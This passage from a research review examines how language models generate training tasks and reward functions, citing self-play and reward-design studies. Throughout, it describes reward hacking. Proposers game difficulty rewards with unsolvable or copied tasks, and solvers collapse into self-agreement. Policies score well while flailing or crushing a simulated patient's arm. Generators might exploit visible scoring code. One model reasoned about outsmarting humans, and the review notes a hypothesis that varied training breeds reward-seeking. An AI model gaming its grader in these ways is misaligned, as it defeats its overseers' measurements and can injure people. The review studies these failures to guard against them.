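In an earlier study, *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) compared many measures of learning progress and also found uniform sampling to be "a surprisingly strong benchmark". One of their measures, target prediction gain, already rewarded a fall in loss on a chosen target task. Learning was somewhat faster with it than with uniform sampling on a set of 169 copying tasks, but Graves and colleagues warn that it is noisy and undervalues easy tasks that a model may need early in training but that don't yet improve its performance on the target task. Training directly on the hardest copying task failed completely.

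Measuring progress after a longer period of practice can help. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to write practice problems for a student model. The student took ten training steps on a batch of these problems, and the teacher's reward was the resulting change in the student's accuracy on hard mathematics problems, each of which the student had originally failed in all 128 attempts. Training directly on the hard problems helped little, while practice on the teacher's problems quadrupled the student's single-attempt success rate on one benchmark. The teacher was therefore rewarded for problems that prepared the student for harder ones, but scoring each batch required training a student on it.

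### Forecasting the next breakthrough

An outer loop can measure how much progress a reward function brings only after running the training. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) ask in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* whether earlier progress can predict later progress, which would show where to direct more effort.

A breakthrough occurs when raising a time limit allows a much shorter program to produce a given piece of data than was possible before. If s is the effort spent since the last breakthrough, the chance of another is roughly 2⁻ˢ, apart from a factor that depends on the length of the data. Ten more units of effort without a breakthrough therefore reduce the chance about a thousandfold. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs matter little, although many practical methods rely on the size of recent progress.

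The forecast depends on where the data comes from. The result holds if random typing produced either the data itself or a program that outputs it, and the second case allows much more progress. Under a third assumption, which also penalises slow programs, the theory predicts almost no further progress. The theory also measures effort in an unusual unit, for which the corresponding running times grow faster than any computable function. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ran every short program on three very simple kinds of computer, including 2.3 billion programs in one language. When they measured effort in ordinary steps, the expected progress still fell as the time since the last breakthrough grew.

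An outer loop could use this forecast to stop training on reward functions that have brought no recent progress. That would save computing time but discard slow discoveries, such as an action that reveals two bits only after ten steps. The forecast is less suitable as a fitness measure. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that it ignores content and propose to handle this through the choice of prior. An agent with a supply of Rayhawk's seeds could look one up whenever progress slowed, and so always appear to have just made a breakthrough.

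### Who fixes the test

To use signed progress as a fitness, an outer loop could train a world model on the experience each policy collects and compare the model's test loss before and after. If every candidate starts with the same model, the initial loss is the same for all of them, so ranking by progress is equivalent to ranking by final loss. The cancellation matters more when one model carries over from candidate to candidate, because a later candidate's score then drops if it makes the model forget what it had learned.

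The outer loop also queries the test once for every candidate. Suppose it compares 26,000 models, the number of programs in Alet and colleagues' search, on 512 test examples with losses capped at 4.6. Even if the models were fixed in advance, the formula gives a 2Δ of about 1.07. In the puzzle experiment, the methods' average final losses all lay between 1.73 and 1.85, a range too narrow for this guarantee to distinguish them. Reducing 2Δ to 0.1 would take about 59,000 examples. Mittal and Gupta note that the formula is pessimistic, but a search that varies its earlier winners also uses past scores to choose new candidates, as their attacker did.

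The designer also has to choose what the test contains, and so decides what is worth learning. If the test for the robot with the room and the keypad consists of recorded movements around the room, the robot gets no reward for learning the keypad. If it consists of key sequences and their images, the robot gets reward for learning all 1,024 of them, because the loss falls from 10 bits to zero.

A fixed test also stops giving reward once the model has learned it, even if the agent later discovers other things. The designer can replace the test, but each new test makes more reward available. A generator with any influence over the replacement could favour subjects that the model initially predicts badly and can quickly learn.

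The generator shouldn't have access to the test either. In *CompassPlay* (2026), a language model generates practice tasks and is rewarded when training on a task would change the solver in the same direction as training on reference problems. This reward estimates progress without measuring it, so Mittal and Gupta's theorem doesn't apply. In a coding experiment, the generator had no access to the 32 reference problems. The method raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics compared with a reward for difficulty.

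In a theorem-proving version, each new task started from a theorem that the generator could see, and that theorem's proof served as the reference. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible tasks were close copies of the theorem they started from, many with only the names changed. With a difficulty reward, the share of copies had fallen below 1% by the 40th round. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty also suppressed the copying. Sundaram and colleagues avoid this shortcut by never showing the teacher the hard problems, and they draw a new sample of those problems for each round of scoring.

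### Learning that nobody wanted

Even a perfectly hidden test shows only that the model now predicts the test data better. The score does not depend on how the policy obtained its experience, so a robot that breaks objects to learn how they break scores as high as a careful one if their models improve equally. Schmidhuber assumes that better explanations of the past can only help, and explicitly leaves aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". Mittal and Gupta describe their result as a condition on measurement, not a safety guarantee. The test may omit something the designer cares about, and an agent that satisfies the bound may still be dangerous.

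*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) shows the difference in an experiment with AI tutors. Earlier work had tested a simulated student on the same problem the tutor had discussed, with the tutor's words still visible, so a tutor could earn a high reward by giving the answer. Macina and colleagues instead tested the student on an unseen variant and hid everything the tutor had said. Giving the answer then neither raised nor lowered the reward. Without further checks, the trained tutor still gave the solution in 61% of conversations, and the student's measured gain was the same.

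Macina and colleagues therefore added a penalty for giving away the solution or stating something false, and the tutors gave away solutions less often. The trained tutors also stopped gradually withdrawing help and assigning independent work, a technique that teachers value. Its benefits come after the conversation ends, so the test took place too early to measure them.

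## Language models that invent tasks for a solver

A task with an automatic checker is a reward function, because a program tests each answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A language model that learns to write such tasks is therefore a reward generator. In self-play, researchers call this model the proposer and call the model that trains on its tasks the solver. A single model often plays both roles, with a different prompt for each.

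The proposer needs its own fitness score. Ideally, this would be how much the solver learns from a task, but measuring that requires training the solver on the task and then testing it, as Sundaram and colleagues did for whole batches. Most systems instead use the solver's failure rate, which they can measure before any training. This score is intrinsic because it refers to no particular task and needs no human judge. The proposer trains directly on the score, so the score may be subject to the adversarial kind of Goodhart effect.

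### The loop in Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model in both roles without any tasks or answers from people. Each task uses a Python program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out whichever of the three is missing. When the missing part is the input or the output, training repeats five steps:

1. The proposer sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new program and input, with an instruction to make them different.
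2. Python runs the program twice. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs.
3. The solver attempts the task several times.
4. Python checks each answer, and the solver earns 1 for a correct one.
5. The proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded, and the system updates the model for both roles.

In one task, the model wrote a program that takes a list of numbers and a target. The program keeps a running total, looks for two totals that differ by the target, and returns the earlier one. It returned 1 on the proposer's input. The solver saw the program and this output, and had to find an input that would produce it. It tried the list [1, 2] with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. Several attempts later it tried [2, −1, 1] with the same target. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2,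 and the last two differ by 1, so the program returns the earlier of them, which is 1. The answer was correct even though it differed from the proposer's input, because this reward function rewards any input that makes the program return 1.

If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

The zero rewards matter because, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), rewarding only the solver's failures pushes proposers towards unsolvable noise, and rewarding only its successes encourages trivial tasks. Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most, but with eight attempts, a task solved once earns 0.875, more than the 0.5 earned by a task solved four times.

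This score has a worthless maximum. Suppose a program puts its input through more rounds of arithmetic than the solver can follow, then returns 0, 1, 2 or 3. It never crashes and always gives the same output, so it passes every check, but the solver can only guess. If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability p, the proposer earns on average

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

A task that the solver can only guess at, with a one-in-four chance of being right, earns an average reward of 0.65, about as high as the formula can go. A task that the solver gets right half the time averages 0.50. The reward for a learnable task also falls as the solver masters it, but the reward for a guessing task doesn't, because the solver's guesses never improve. Zhao and colleagues report no tasks of this kind, and their proposer may never have produced anything close to one. They did see a milder failure when they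 required new programs to build on earlier ones to make the tasks harder. The model often wrote programs that just returned the earlier program's result.

The loop raised the average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on tasks that people had collected. But little of this gain seems to come from the proposer's reward. In a test on a related model, the average fell from 46.8 to 45.4 when only the solver was trained, and to 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw its earlier tasks.

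### Seven configurations

In that loop, a filter removed the proposer's programs if they crashed or gave inconsistent outputs. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without the filter. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and predict their output, and varied three parts of the loop.

The solver's reward was either grounded or intrinsic. The grounded reward compared the solver's answer with Python's actual output. The intrinsic reward for each of 16 answers to the same task was the share of the 16 that matched it. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's accuracy over eight further attempts. Accuracy meant agreement with Python's output in the grounded version and with the proposer's claimed output in the intrinsic version. The filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter off,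 the system admitted anything it could parse.

Pu and colleagues also built a counterpart to the coding task that removes some of Python's complications. It uses a small language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
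| Grounded | Grounded | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the model learned in every run with the filter but ended far below the untrained model in every run without it. Models trained without the filter also collapsed on two other tests, finding inputs and writing code. With the filter on, replacing both grounded rewards with intrinsic ones lowered performance by only 0.04.

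### How the solver collapses

With the intrinsic reward, the solver can get the maximum score by always agreeing with itself. Suppose 6 of its 16 answers are correct and the other 10 all give the same wrong number. Each correct answer earns 6/16 = 0.375 and each wrong one earns 10/16 = 0.625, so training makes the wrong number more common. Once all 16 agree, they all earn 1. Training uses only differences in reward within the group, so it can no longer correct the solver. Pu and colleagues found that without the filter, the gap between this reward and real accuracy reached about 1.0, the largest possible, within roughly 200 steps.

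Here, bad tasks earned high reward and so did a lot of damage, because agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks.

The grounded solver failed for a different reason. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on side effects, on how Python displays decimals, or on an internal ordering that changes from run to run. For example, a program might put words in a set and list them in whatever order Python stores them. Even a solver that traces the program correctly may give the wrong order. As such programs filled the training pool, the grounded reward stopped reflecting the solver's skill.

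Programs with unpredictable outputs are an example of the noisy TV problem. Pu and colleagues define the proposer's reward as 1 minus the solver's accuracy and, unlike Absolute Zero, don't set it to zero for tasks the solver always fails, so these programs earn close to the maximum. Running each program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ removes most of them, since a program with k equally likely outputs passes with probability 1/k.

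The twin task separates the two failures. Its programs cannot be ambiguous, and the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy on it without the filter. The intrinsic solvers still got worse, so quirks of Python can't explain their collapse. The twin task is weaker evidence that filtering helps. Each score comes from 150 test problems, which implies a standard error of about 0.04, so the unfiltered run that reached 0.58 is hard to distinguish from the filtered one at 0.60.

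### A better-informed proposer

Pu and colleagues found that, in an unfiltered loop with an intrinsic solver in Python, grounding the proposer's reward in the truth made the loop collapse faster. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the grounded proposer writing cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver settles into agreement more quickly, whether or not its answers are right.

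This explanation does not fit well with the rest of their results. The filter also leaves only clean programs, yet the same pair of rewards reached 0.67 with the filter on. The comparison also relies on the speeds of just two runs. On the twin task, the loop with the grounded proposer ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. The faster collapse may be real, but its cause is still unknown.

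### A leaking filter

Pu and colleagues then loosened the filter in steps, using intrinsic rewards for both roles. Valid programs always passed, and invalid ones passed with a set probability ε between 0 and 1.

At ε = 0.05, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on training tasks jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, but its accuracy on separate test problems of the same type hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. That test accuracy was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20, then fell to 0.004 at ε = 0.40. A broader average over several kinds of test did not reflect this collapse. It was 0.329 at ε = 0.40, slightly above its starting value, and dropped below that value only at ε = 0.70.

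The share of invalid tasks in the pool depends on both ε and what the proposer writes. If nine in ten proposals are invalid, and the filter admits 5% of those and all of the valid ones, 31% of the admitted tasks are invalid. Even if the filter's error rate is fixed, this share rises as the proposer gets worse.

Loosening the filter late didn't help either. In one run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then loosened to ε = 0.05. This run matched the strict run until step 400, but by step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. Yet the same leak did almost no harm when it was there from the start. Either late leaks are worse or single runs vary a lot, and this experiment isn't enough to determine which.

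A strict filter also leaves the solver with few new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. The solver learned quickly for the first 160 steps, more slowly from old tasks until about step 440, and then hardly at all. Pu and colleagues found that leaks didn't relieve this shortage. They suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

### Valid theorems that teach little

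Mathematics allows a much stricter filter. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so an invalid proof earns no reward. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 theorems, for far longer than earlier self-play experiments. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler related one. The proposer earned more reward for theorems the solver rarely proved, and none for those it never proved or proved too easily.

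Even so, the tasks degenerated. By the end, over 80% of the proposed theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B", and these had become long and convoluted, presumably because long lists of alternatives were an easy way to make a theorem hard. Lean could check the proofs, but practising on such theorems did not help the solver with its targets.

Bailey and colleagues fixed this with a third model, the Guide, which scores each proposed theorem for relevance to the target and for clarity. The proposer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score. With the Guide, "or" conclusions stayed about as common as in the original theorems. The full system could eventually solve an estimated 7% more theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds, it had solved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts per theorem.

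The Guide is a copy of the starting model, but its standards came from the researchers, who read the proposed theorems during a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

### Gating the reward on sound tasks

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, start from a related problem: a proposer rewarded for difficulty can fake it by writing tasks that are badly posed or have no solution. Their proposer earns

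r = V × (1 − 2|s − ½|)

where s is the solver's success rate, and V is 1 for a valid task and 0 for any other. The reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, and an invalid task earns nothing however hard it looks.

A task is valid if it has the right format, passes a checking program and has a reference answer that matches the solver's most common answer across several attempts. The checking programs come from a library of "skills", packages of instructions and examples that also guide the proposer. The system adds skills and retires old ones during training. Half the training tasks come from skills, and the proposer writes the other half freely.

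The table shows average accuracy on tests in which a model has to call software tools correctly. In unguided self-play, the system filters finished tasks but gives the proposer no skills.

| Model | Before training | Unguided self-play | Skill Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.2 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 57.2 | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
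| Ministral-3-14B | 22.2 | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Without help, Ministral-3-8B wrote almost no valid tasks, so filtering alone left it little to learn from. On logic puzzles, unguided self-play produced no usable tasks for any model, while Skill Self-Play raised accuracy by 1.0 to 12.0 points.

The unguided version also filters its tasks, so these comparisons mainly measure the effect of the skills. Huang and colleagues report no run with skills but without the gate. Checking against the solver's most common answer rejects sound tasks when most attempts give the same wrong answer.

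### Paying for the direction of learning

Two tasks of equal difficulty can teach quite different things. *CompassPlay* therefore replaces the difficulty reward with

r = cos(g, g_ref)

Here g is the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution to the new task, and g_ref is the gradient on a set of reference problems. The reward is 1 if training on either would move the solver's weights in the same direction, 0 if the directions are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine doesn't depend on the gradients' size, so a proposer can't raise its reward just by proposing tasks that produce larger gradients.

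The gains over the difficulty reward, 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics, come from three runs each, and the mathematics results varied between runs by about as much as the gain. The new reward also takes more computation. In coding, the difficulty reward led 55.0 to 53.2 after 40 GPU-hours but trailed 56.9 to 57.9 after 69. In theorem proving, once a novelty factor had stopped the copying described earlier, the method solved 2,031 theorems in 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. It needed 40% fewer GPU-hours than the difficulty reward to reach 2,010.

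The same experiments raise doubts about the difficulty reward. In a single run that trained only the solver, mathematics accuracy reached 48.0%, above the 47.7% average with a difficulty reward for the proposer. In coding, however, the difficulty reward improved results by 1.9 points.

### Predicting a task's value from a model's internals

Testing each proposed task on the solver is slow when one attempt takes many minutes, as it can in software engineering. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a small classifier to predict which tasks are useful. They first collect a set of tasks and label each one useful if the solver succeeds in one to three of eight attempts. They then run each task through a frozen copy of the proposer and train the classifier to predict the label from the copy's internal activity. The proposer is trained without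 running the solver, using the classifier's score as the reward for valid tasks and a fixed penalty for invalid ones.

The classifiers were only 59% to 66% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, but they roughly doubled the share of useful tasks. In coding, that share rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a solver with 3 billion parameters and from 5.3% to 12.6% for one with 7 billion. When the proposer had to plant bugs in unfamiliar software projects, the share of useful bugs rose from 9.8% to 19.6% in a test that used three attempts. Training with real solver attempts in the loop reached only 14.0% for the smaller coding solver and used more than twice as many attempts.

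But the tasks became less varied. After training, about 74% of the coding tasks for the smaller solver were about sorting, whereas the most common topic had made up 32% before training. Taking the lower score of two classifiers reduced this only to 69%, and the share of useful tasks fell to 17.3%. A task counts as useful if a fixed solver sometimes succeeds at it, so the classifier predicts a measure of difficulty that is itself a proxy for learning. Wolf and colleagues also didn't train a solver on the new tasks. A solver could soon stop learning from a set of tasks that is three-quarters sorting, even if the set scores well.

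### Does filtering matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter, not the reward, determines whether self-play is stable. Their Python results strongly support this for the rewards they tried. The three later remedies are also consistent with it, since they all keep a validity check and change the reward. When Wolf and colleagues compared a strict check in the reward with a softer one and with none, the strict check gave the best balance of useful and varied tasks.

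The conclusion is too broad in one respect, because Pu and colleagues tested only one basic proposer reward, failure rate, measured in two ways. A version that gave no reward for tasks the solver always fails would have removed much of the incentive to write unpredictable programs, and might have delayed or prevented the collapse. On the twin task, a grounded solver reward prevented collapse without a filter, though it produced no clear learning.

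Stability is also a low standard. Lean's checks are about as strict as a filter can be, yet Bailey and colleagues' proposer still came to propose theorems that taught little. Pu and colleagues' filter would accept the program that returns an unguessable number from 0 to 3. Filtering for validity removes the random screen from the robot's world but leaves the keypad, because pressing keys is a valid task with a definite answer. Selecting tasks whose answers are worth learning requires a suitable reward or a filter that, like the Guide, judges more than validity.

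The filter takes priority because without it the loop may destroy abilities the model already had. With the filter in place, the measured gains from better rewards range from a couple of points to continued progress where training would otherwise have plateaued. The larger gains appear in longer runs.

### Tasks that no program can check

Most of what people want from a language model, such as a good essay or a promising hypothesis, can't be checked by a program. CoT-Self-Instruct, a method covered in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, filters verifiable tasks by agreement among answers and the rest with a preference model. Agreement is a risky filter because a task also passes when the solver keeps making the same mistake.

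Model judges can also be misled by length, formatting or a confident tone. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine judges on 150 examples designed around such features. The judges preferred the right answer in only 36% to 54% of cases without further guidance, and in 64% to 84% when given a rubric listing what to look for.

Pu and colleagues' loop still worked with a 20% leak, but that may not make a judge's 16% error rate tolerable. Their leaks were random, while a proposer that trains against a judge can learn which flaws the judge overlooks. On the other hand, Yu and colleagues chose their examples to be misleading, so judges should do better on ordinary ones. Nobody has yet repeated the leakage experiment with a judge as the filter. Somebody also has to write the rubric and, judging by the Guide's history, read the proposer's output and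 revise the rubric as new flaws appear.

In interactive environments, the proposer can show that a task is possible by doing it. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer explores, completes a task of its own and then describes it. The system saves the state the proposer reached, and the solver succeeds if it brings the environment to a matching state. The solver earns partial credit for reaching saved intermediate states. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps, an agent trained this way completed 59.7% of the test tasks, compared with 62.7% for one trained on tasks written by people.

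This needs no judge, but it needs an environment that the system can reset and compare state by state, which an essay doesn't provide. It also confirms only that the task is possible. A proposer that deleted all of a user's messages would have demonstrated a possible task and supplied an exact check for it. Python's checks are just as narrow, because they cover only the finished programs and answers. Zhao and colleagues found that one of their models had written in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and nothing in the reward discouraged such reasoning.

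## Language models that write reward functions, and the safety of automating them

In self-play, a language model writes a task, and the task's checker serves as the reward function. Robotics researchers more often choose the task themselves and have the model write the reward function as a program. The outer loop then usually ranks these programs by success at the task. This should be safer than ranking by an intrinsic score, because a person has specified what the policy should do, but some of the winning policies still behave badly.

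### One run of Eureka

Much of the later work follows a system from 2023. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of a task and the parts of the environment's code that define its states and actions, without any reward code. A run consisted of five rounds of the same steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs.
2. The system trained a policy on each program that worked.
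3. It scored each policy on the task, for example by how often the policy succeeded.
4. It kept the program with the best score and summarised its training in text, listing how the task score and each part of the reward had changed.
5. GPT-4 read the program and the summary, then wrote 16 revised programs.

Ma and colleagues made five separate runs per task, so a search covered up to 400 programs.

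One published example is a reward function for turning an object in a robot hand. The first version was the sum of exp(−20d), where d is zero when the object has the right orientation, and the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip. The distance term rewards the hand for moving its fingers away. GPT-4 later replaced it with exp(−10 × distance), which rewards closeness, and added a term labeled an angular velocity penalty. When the object spins faster than 0.5, this term subtracts 0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) from the reward. The penalty is nearly 0.2 just above the threshold but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so spinning slightly too fast is penalized more than spinning much too fast.

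Ma and colleagues present these changes as improvements, and they may well improve the task score. The outer loop scores a program only by the policy it trains, so a mistake in the code can remain if it doesn't lower the score. A reviewer who trusted the word "penalty" would misunderstand what the program rewards.

Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Later systems kept the loop but changed how it searches. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) arranges the reward programs in a tree so that the search can return to an earlier branch. Early programs for hard tasks often score near zero, so the system also has the language model estimate how likely each program is to produce an expert policy, and uses the estimate to decide which branch to extend.

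*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model in three roles. An Explorer proposes unusual rewards, a Guardian makes cautious repairs to the best one, and an Evolver combines good ones. On six robot tasks, this system averaged 2.49 and Eureka averaged 1.46, on a scale where the experts' rewards score 1.

### What the outer loop ranks by

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reimplements 14 published methods in its benchmark, BIRD. None of them ranks candidates by an intrinsic score. Eight, including Eureka, rank candidates by a benchmark score. RDA ranks them by a vision-language model's ratings, and a method for the racing game Gran Turismo ranks them by a language model's preferences between pairs of agents. Two methods do no ranking. The remaining two are simplified versions of early methods, including the search over thirst and hunger by Singh and colleagues.

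Some systems come close to selecting rewards by an intrinsic score. The Explorer in *R2E* looks for novelty when proposing rewards, but task performance decides which ones are kept. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) uses task success as the fitness but notes that its loop, LIMEN, would accept any other measure. Replacing task success with empowerment would therefore require little new engineering. The clearest examples are in other families of reward generator. Alet and colleagues' search ranked programs by coverage, and self-play systems reward proposers when the solver fails.

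BIRD compared six of the methods on 21 robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards, and most methods trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which evolves several groups of candidates in parallel, did best in three of the four sets of tasks, and the other methods were hard to tell apart. BIRD also tested 30 design choices, such as showing the model its earlier attempts. Only four clearly helped, including using task success as the fitness.

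A search can still do well without access to the benchmark score. The researchers combined simple choices into two new methods, which took first and second place overall. The second-place method ranked candidates only by a vision-language model's ratings. But those ratings measured completion of a stated task, so this success doesn't show that a score not tied to a task would work.

The generated rewards also did not become more like the hand-written ones over five rounds. Similarity to the hand-written reward had almost no correlation with the benchmark score (−0.08 in one set of tasks and 0.08 in another). This agrees with the early result that the best reward function need not resemble the fitness. Comparing a generated program with a trusted one therefore does little to predict the policy it will train.

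### High scores for strange and harmful behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies on how fully each policy completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked. This table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Set of tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
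|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm moves objects) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated robots) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (a robot arm cares for a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walks or crawls) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

These figures are rough because they come from only two raters, both authors of the paper. The 95% interval for Assistax runs from 0.00 to 0.76. The raters agreed less about naturalness (correlation 0.54) than about completion (0.83).

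On HumanoidBench, nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward (the hand-written reward that comes with the benchmark), but raters judged all nine unnatural. Policies flailed their limbs instead of walking or crawling. To check whether training had merely found odd solutions, the researchers scripted two policies. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the learned policies. The reference reward therefore gives high scores to these behaviours whatever the training method.

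A more dangerous failure occurred in Assistax, where a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons. That is about the weight of 300 kilograms, and enough to cause severe pain. Such a moment could easily go unnoticed in the benchmark score, which is the fraction of 1,000 steps on which the tool is in place and a condition on force holds. One step of extreme force lowers the score by at most 0.001. However, the policy scored badly on a separate Assistax reward based on human preferences.

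Watching the video is not enough to catch this, because force is hard to see. The raters scored the Assistax policies higher than the benchmark did, partly because the arm held a plausible pose and the camera often didn't show whether the tool touched its target.

A vision-language model has the same difficulty. It judges candidates from 20 evenly spaced frames, or one for every 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode, so a dangerous push that lasted ten steps would appear in a frame about one time in five. The model's ratings were also least accurate for the best policies, where they differed from the benchmark score by an average of 0.42. The human ratings differed by about 0.23 at every level of performance. Accuracy matters most for the best policies because an outer loop has to choose among high scorers.

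The researchers expect the gap between score and naturalness to grow as the search methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective, but they did not test this.

### Replacing the task score

None of these studies had a language model write reward functions for an outer loop that ranks them by empowerment, coverage or information gain, so any claim about how such a system would behave is an inference.

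Without a stated purpose, nobody could probably say when a policy had failed. The raters knew that flailing was wrong because the task was to walk. If the outer loop had selected the same policy for its empowerment, they would have had no such task to judge it against. They could still object to the behaviour, but they would have to supply their own standard for every new kind of behaviour the search produced.

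A small experiment shows how training can drift when a reward has no outside standard. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter language model on its own 0-to-9 ratings of its answers, with no criteria for the ratings. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced very different models. Some claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and another praised its own answer as worth "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls it a toy project, and the rating served as an inner-loop reward, not as a fitness. An intrinsic score would be more stable because its formula is fixed, but it would not show which of these models was an improvement.

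An agent can also cause harm without lowering an intrinsic score. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a sandbox whose automated scorer checks only whether an agent completed its task, so the action that completes the task earns reward in every situation, including those where people would object to it. An intrinsic score checks neither task completion nor whether people would object.

Selecting reward generators by an intrinsic score may even favour harmful behaviour. Suppose a force sensor reads to the nearest 10 newtons, and the fitness measures the control a policy exercises, as in the two correlation studies. A policy that varies its push evenly between 0 and 100 newtons produces 11 different readings and scores 3.5 bits. One that varies it between 0 and 3,000 newtons produces 301 readings and scores 8.2 bits. The outer loop would select the second policy because it scores higher,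 even though it injures the patient.

A capable generator might also exploit the scoring code. Eureka originally gave the language model only the code that defines states and actions, which would probably leave out the code for the score. But the BIRD versions of Eureka and several other methods show the model all the source code except the reference reward. If the code for an intrinsic score were in the same files, the model could read it and write rewards that exploit the score's weaknesses. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* gives some reason for concern. Language models trained in its four games with loopholes, including flawed proxy metrics and self-evaluation, often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Most reward-design methods don't train the language model further, so the model lacks that direct incentive, but the feedback after each round still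 directs it towards whatever scored well.

Hiding the code would be of limited help because the formulas for empowerment and coverage are public, and a model whose training data describes the noisy TV already has one way to raise coverage. Public benchmarks have the same problem, and the BIRD paper acknowledges that its models may have seen some of the tasks before.

LIMEN would create a further risk, because its language model writes the agent's observations as well as its reward. If the outer loop computed an intrinsic score from those observations, the generator could raise the score without changing the agent's behaviour. A step counter in the observation would give a motionless robot about 10 bits of observation entropy over 1,000 steps. A record of the last ten presses of two buttons would give it 10 bits of empowerment, as much as the keypad, even if the buttons did nothing. Jaswal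 and colleagues reject programs with constant rewards or malformed observations, but these programs would pass both checks. To prevent this, the designer would have to compute the score from variables the generator cannot redefine.

### Varied rewards and reward-seeking

A reward generator can easily produce thousands of reward functions, and developers may want to train one large model on many of them. Such training could teach the model to pursue reward for its own sake. A reward-seeking model tries to work out what its grader will score highly and does that, even if that isn't what the task was meant to achieve.

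Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a model's traits more or less common. Variety in training may be one such pressure. According to a hypothesis in *Physics of RL*, it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because reasoning about the grader can earn reward in almost any environment, whereas many other habits earn it in only a few.

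To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a model's ordinary behaviour has a weight of 1, a habit that earns reward in only one environment has a weight of 0.001, and reasoning about the grader has a weight of 0.000001. The ordinary behaviour stays at 1, and each update doubles the weight of any other strategy that earns reward in the current environment. After 20 updates in the environment that rewards the habit, the habit has a weight of about 1,049 and reasoning about the grader about 1.05, so the habit accounts for nearly everything the model does.

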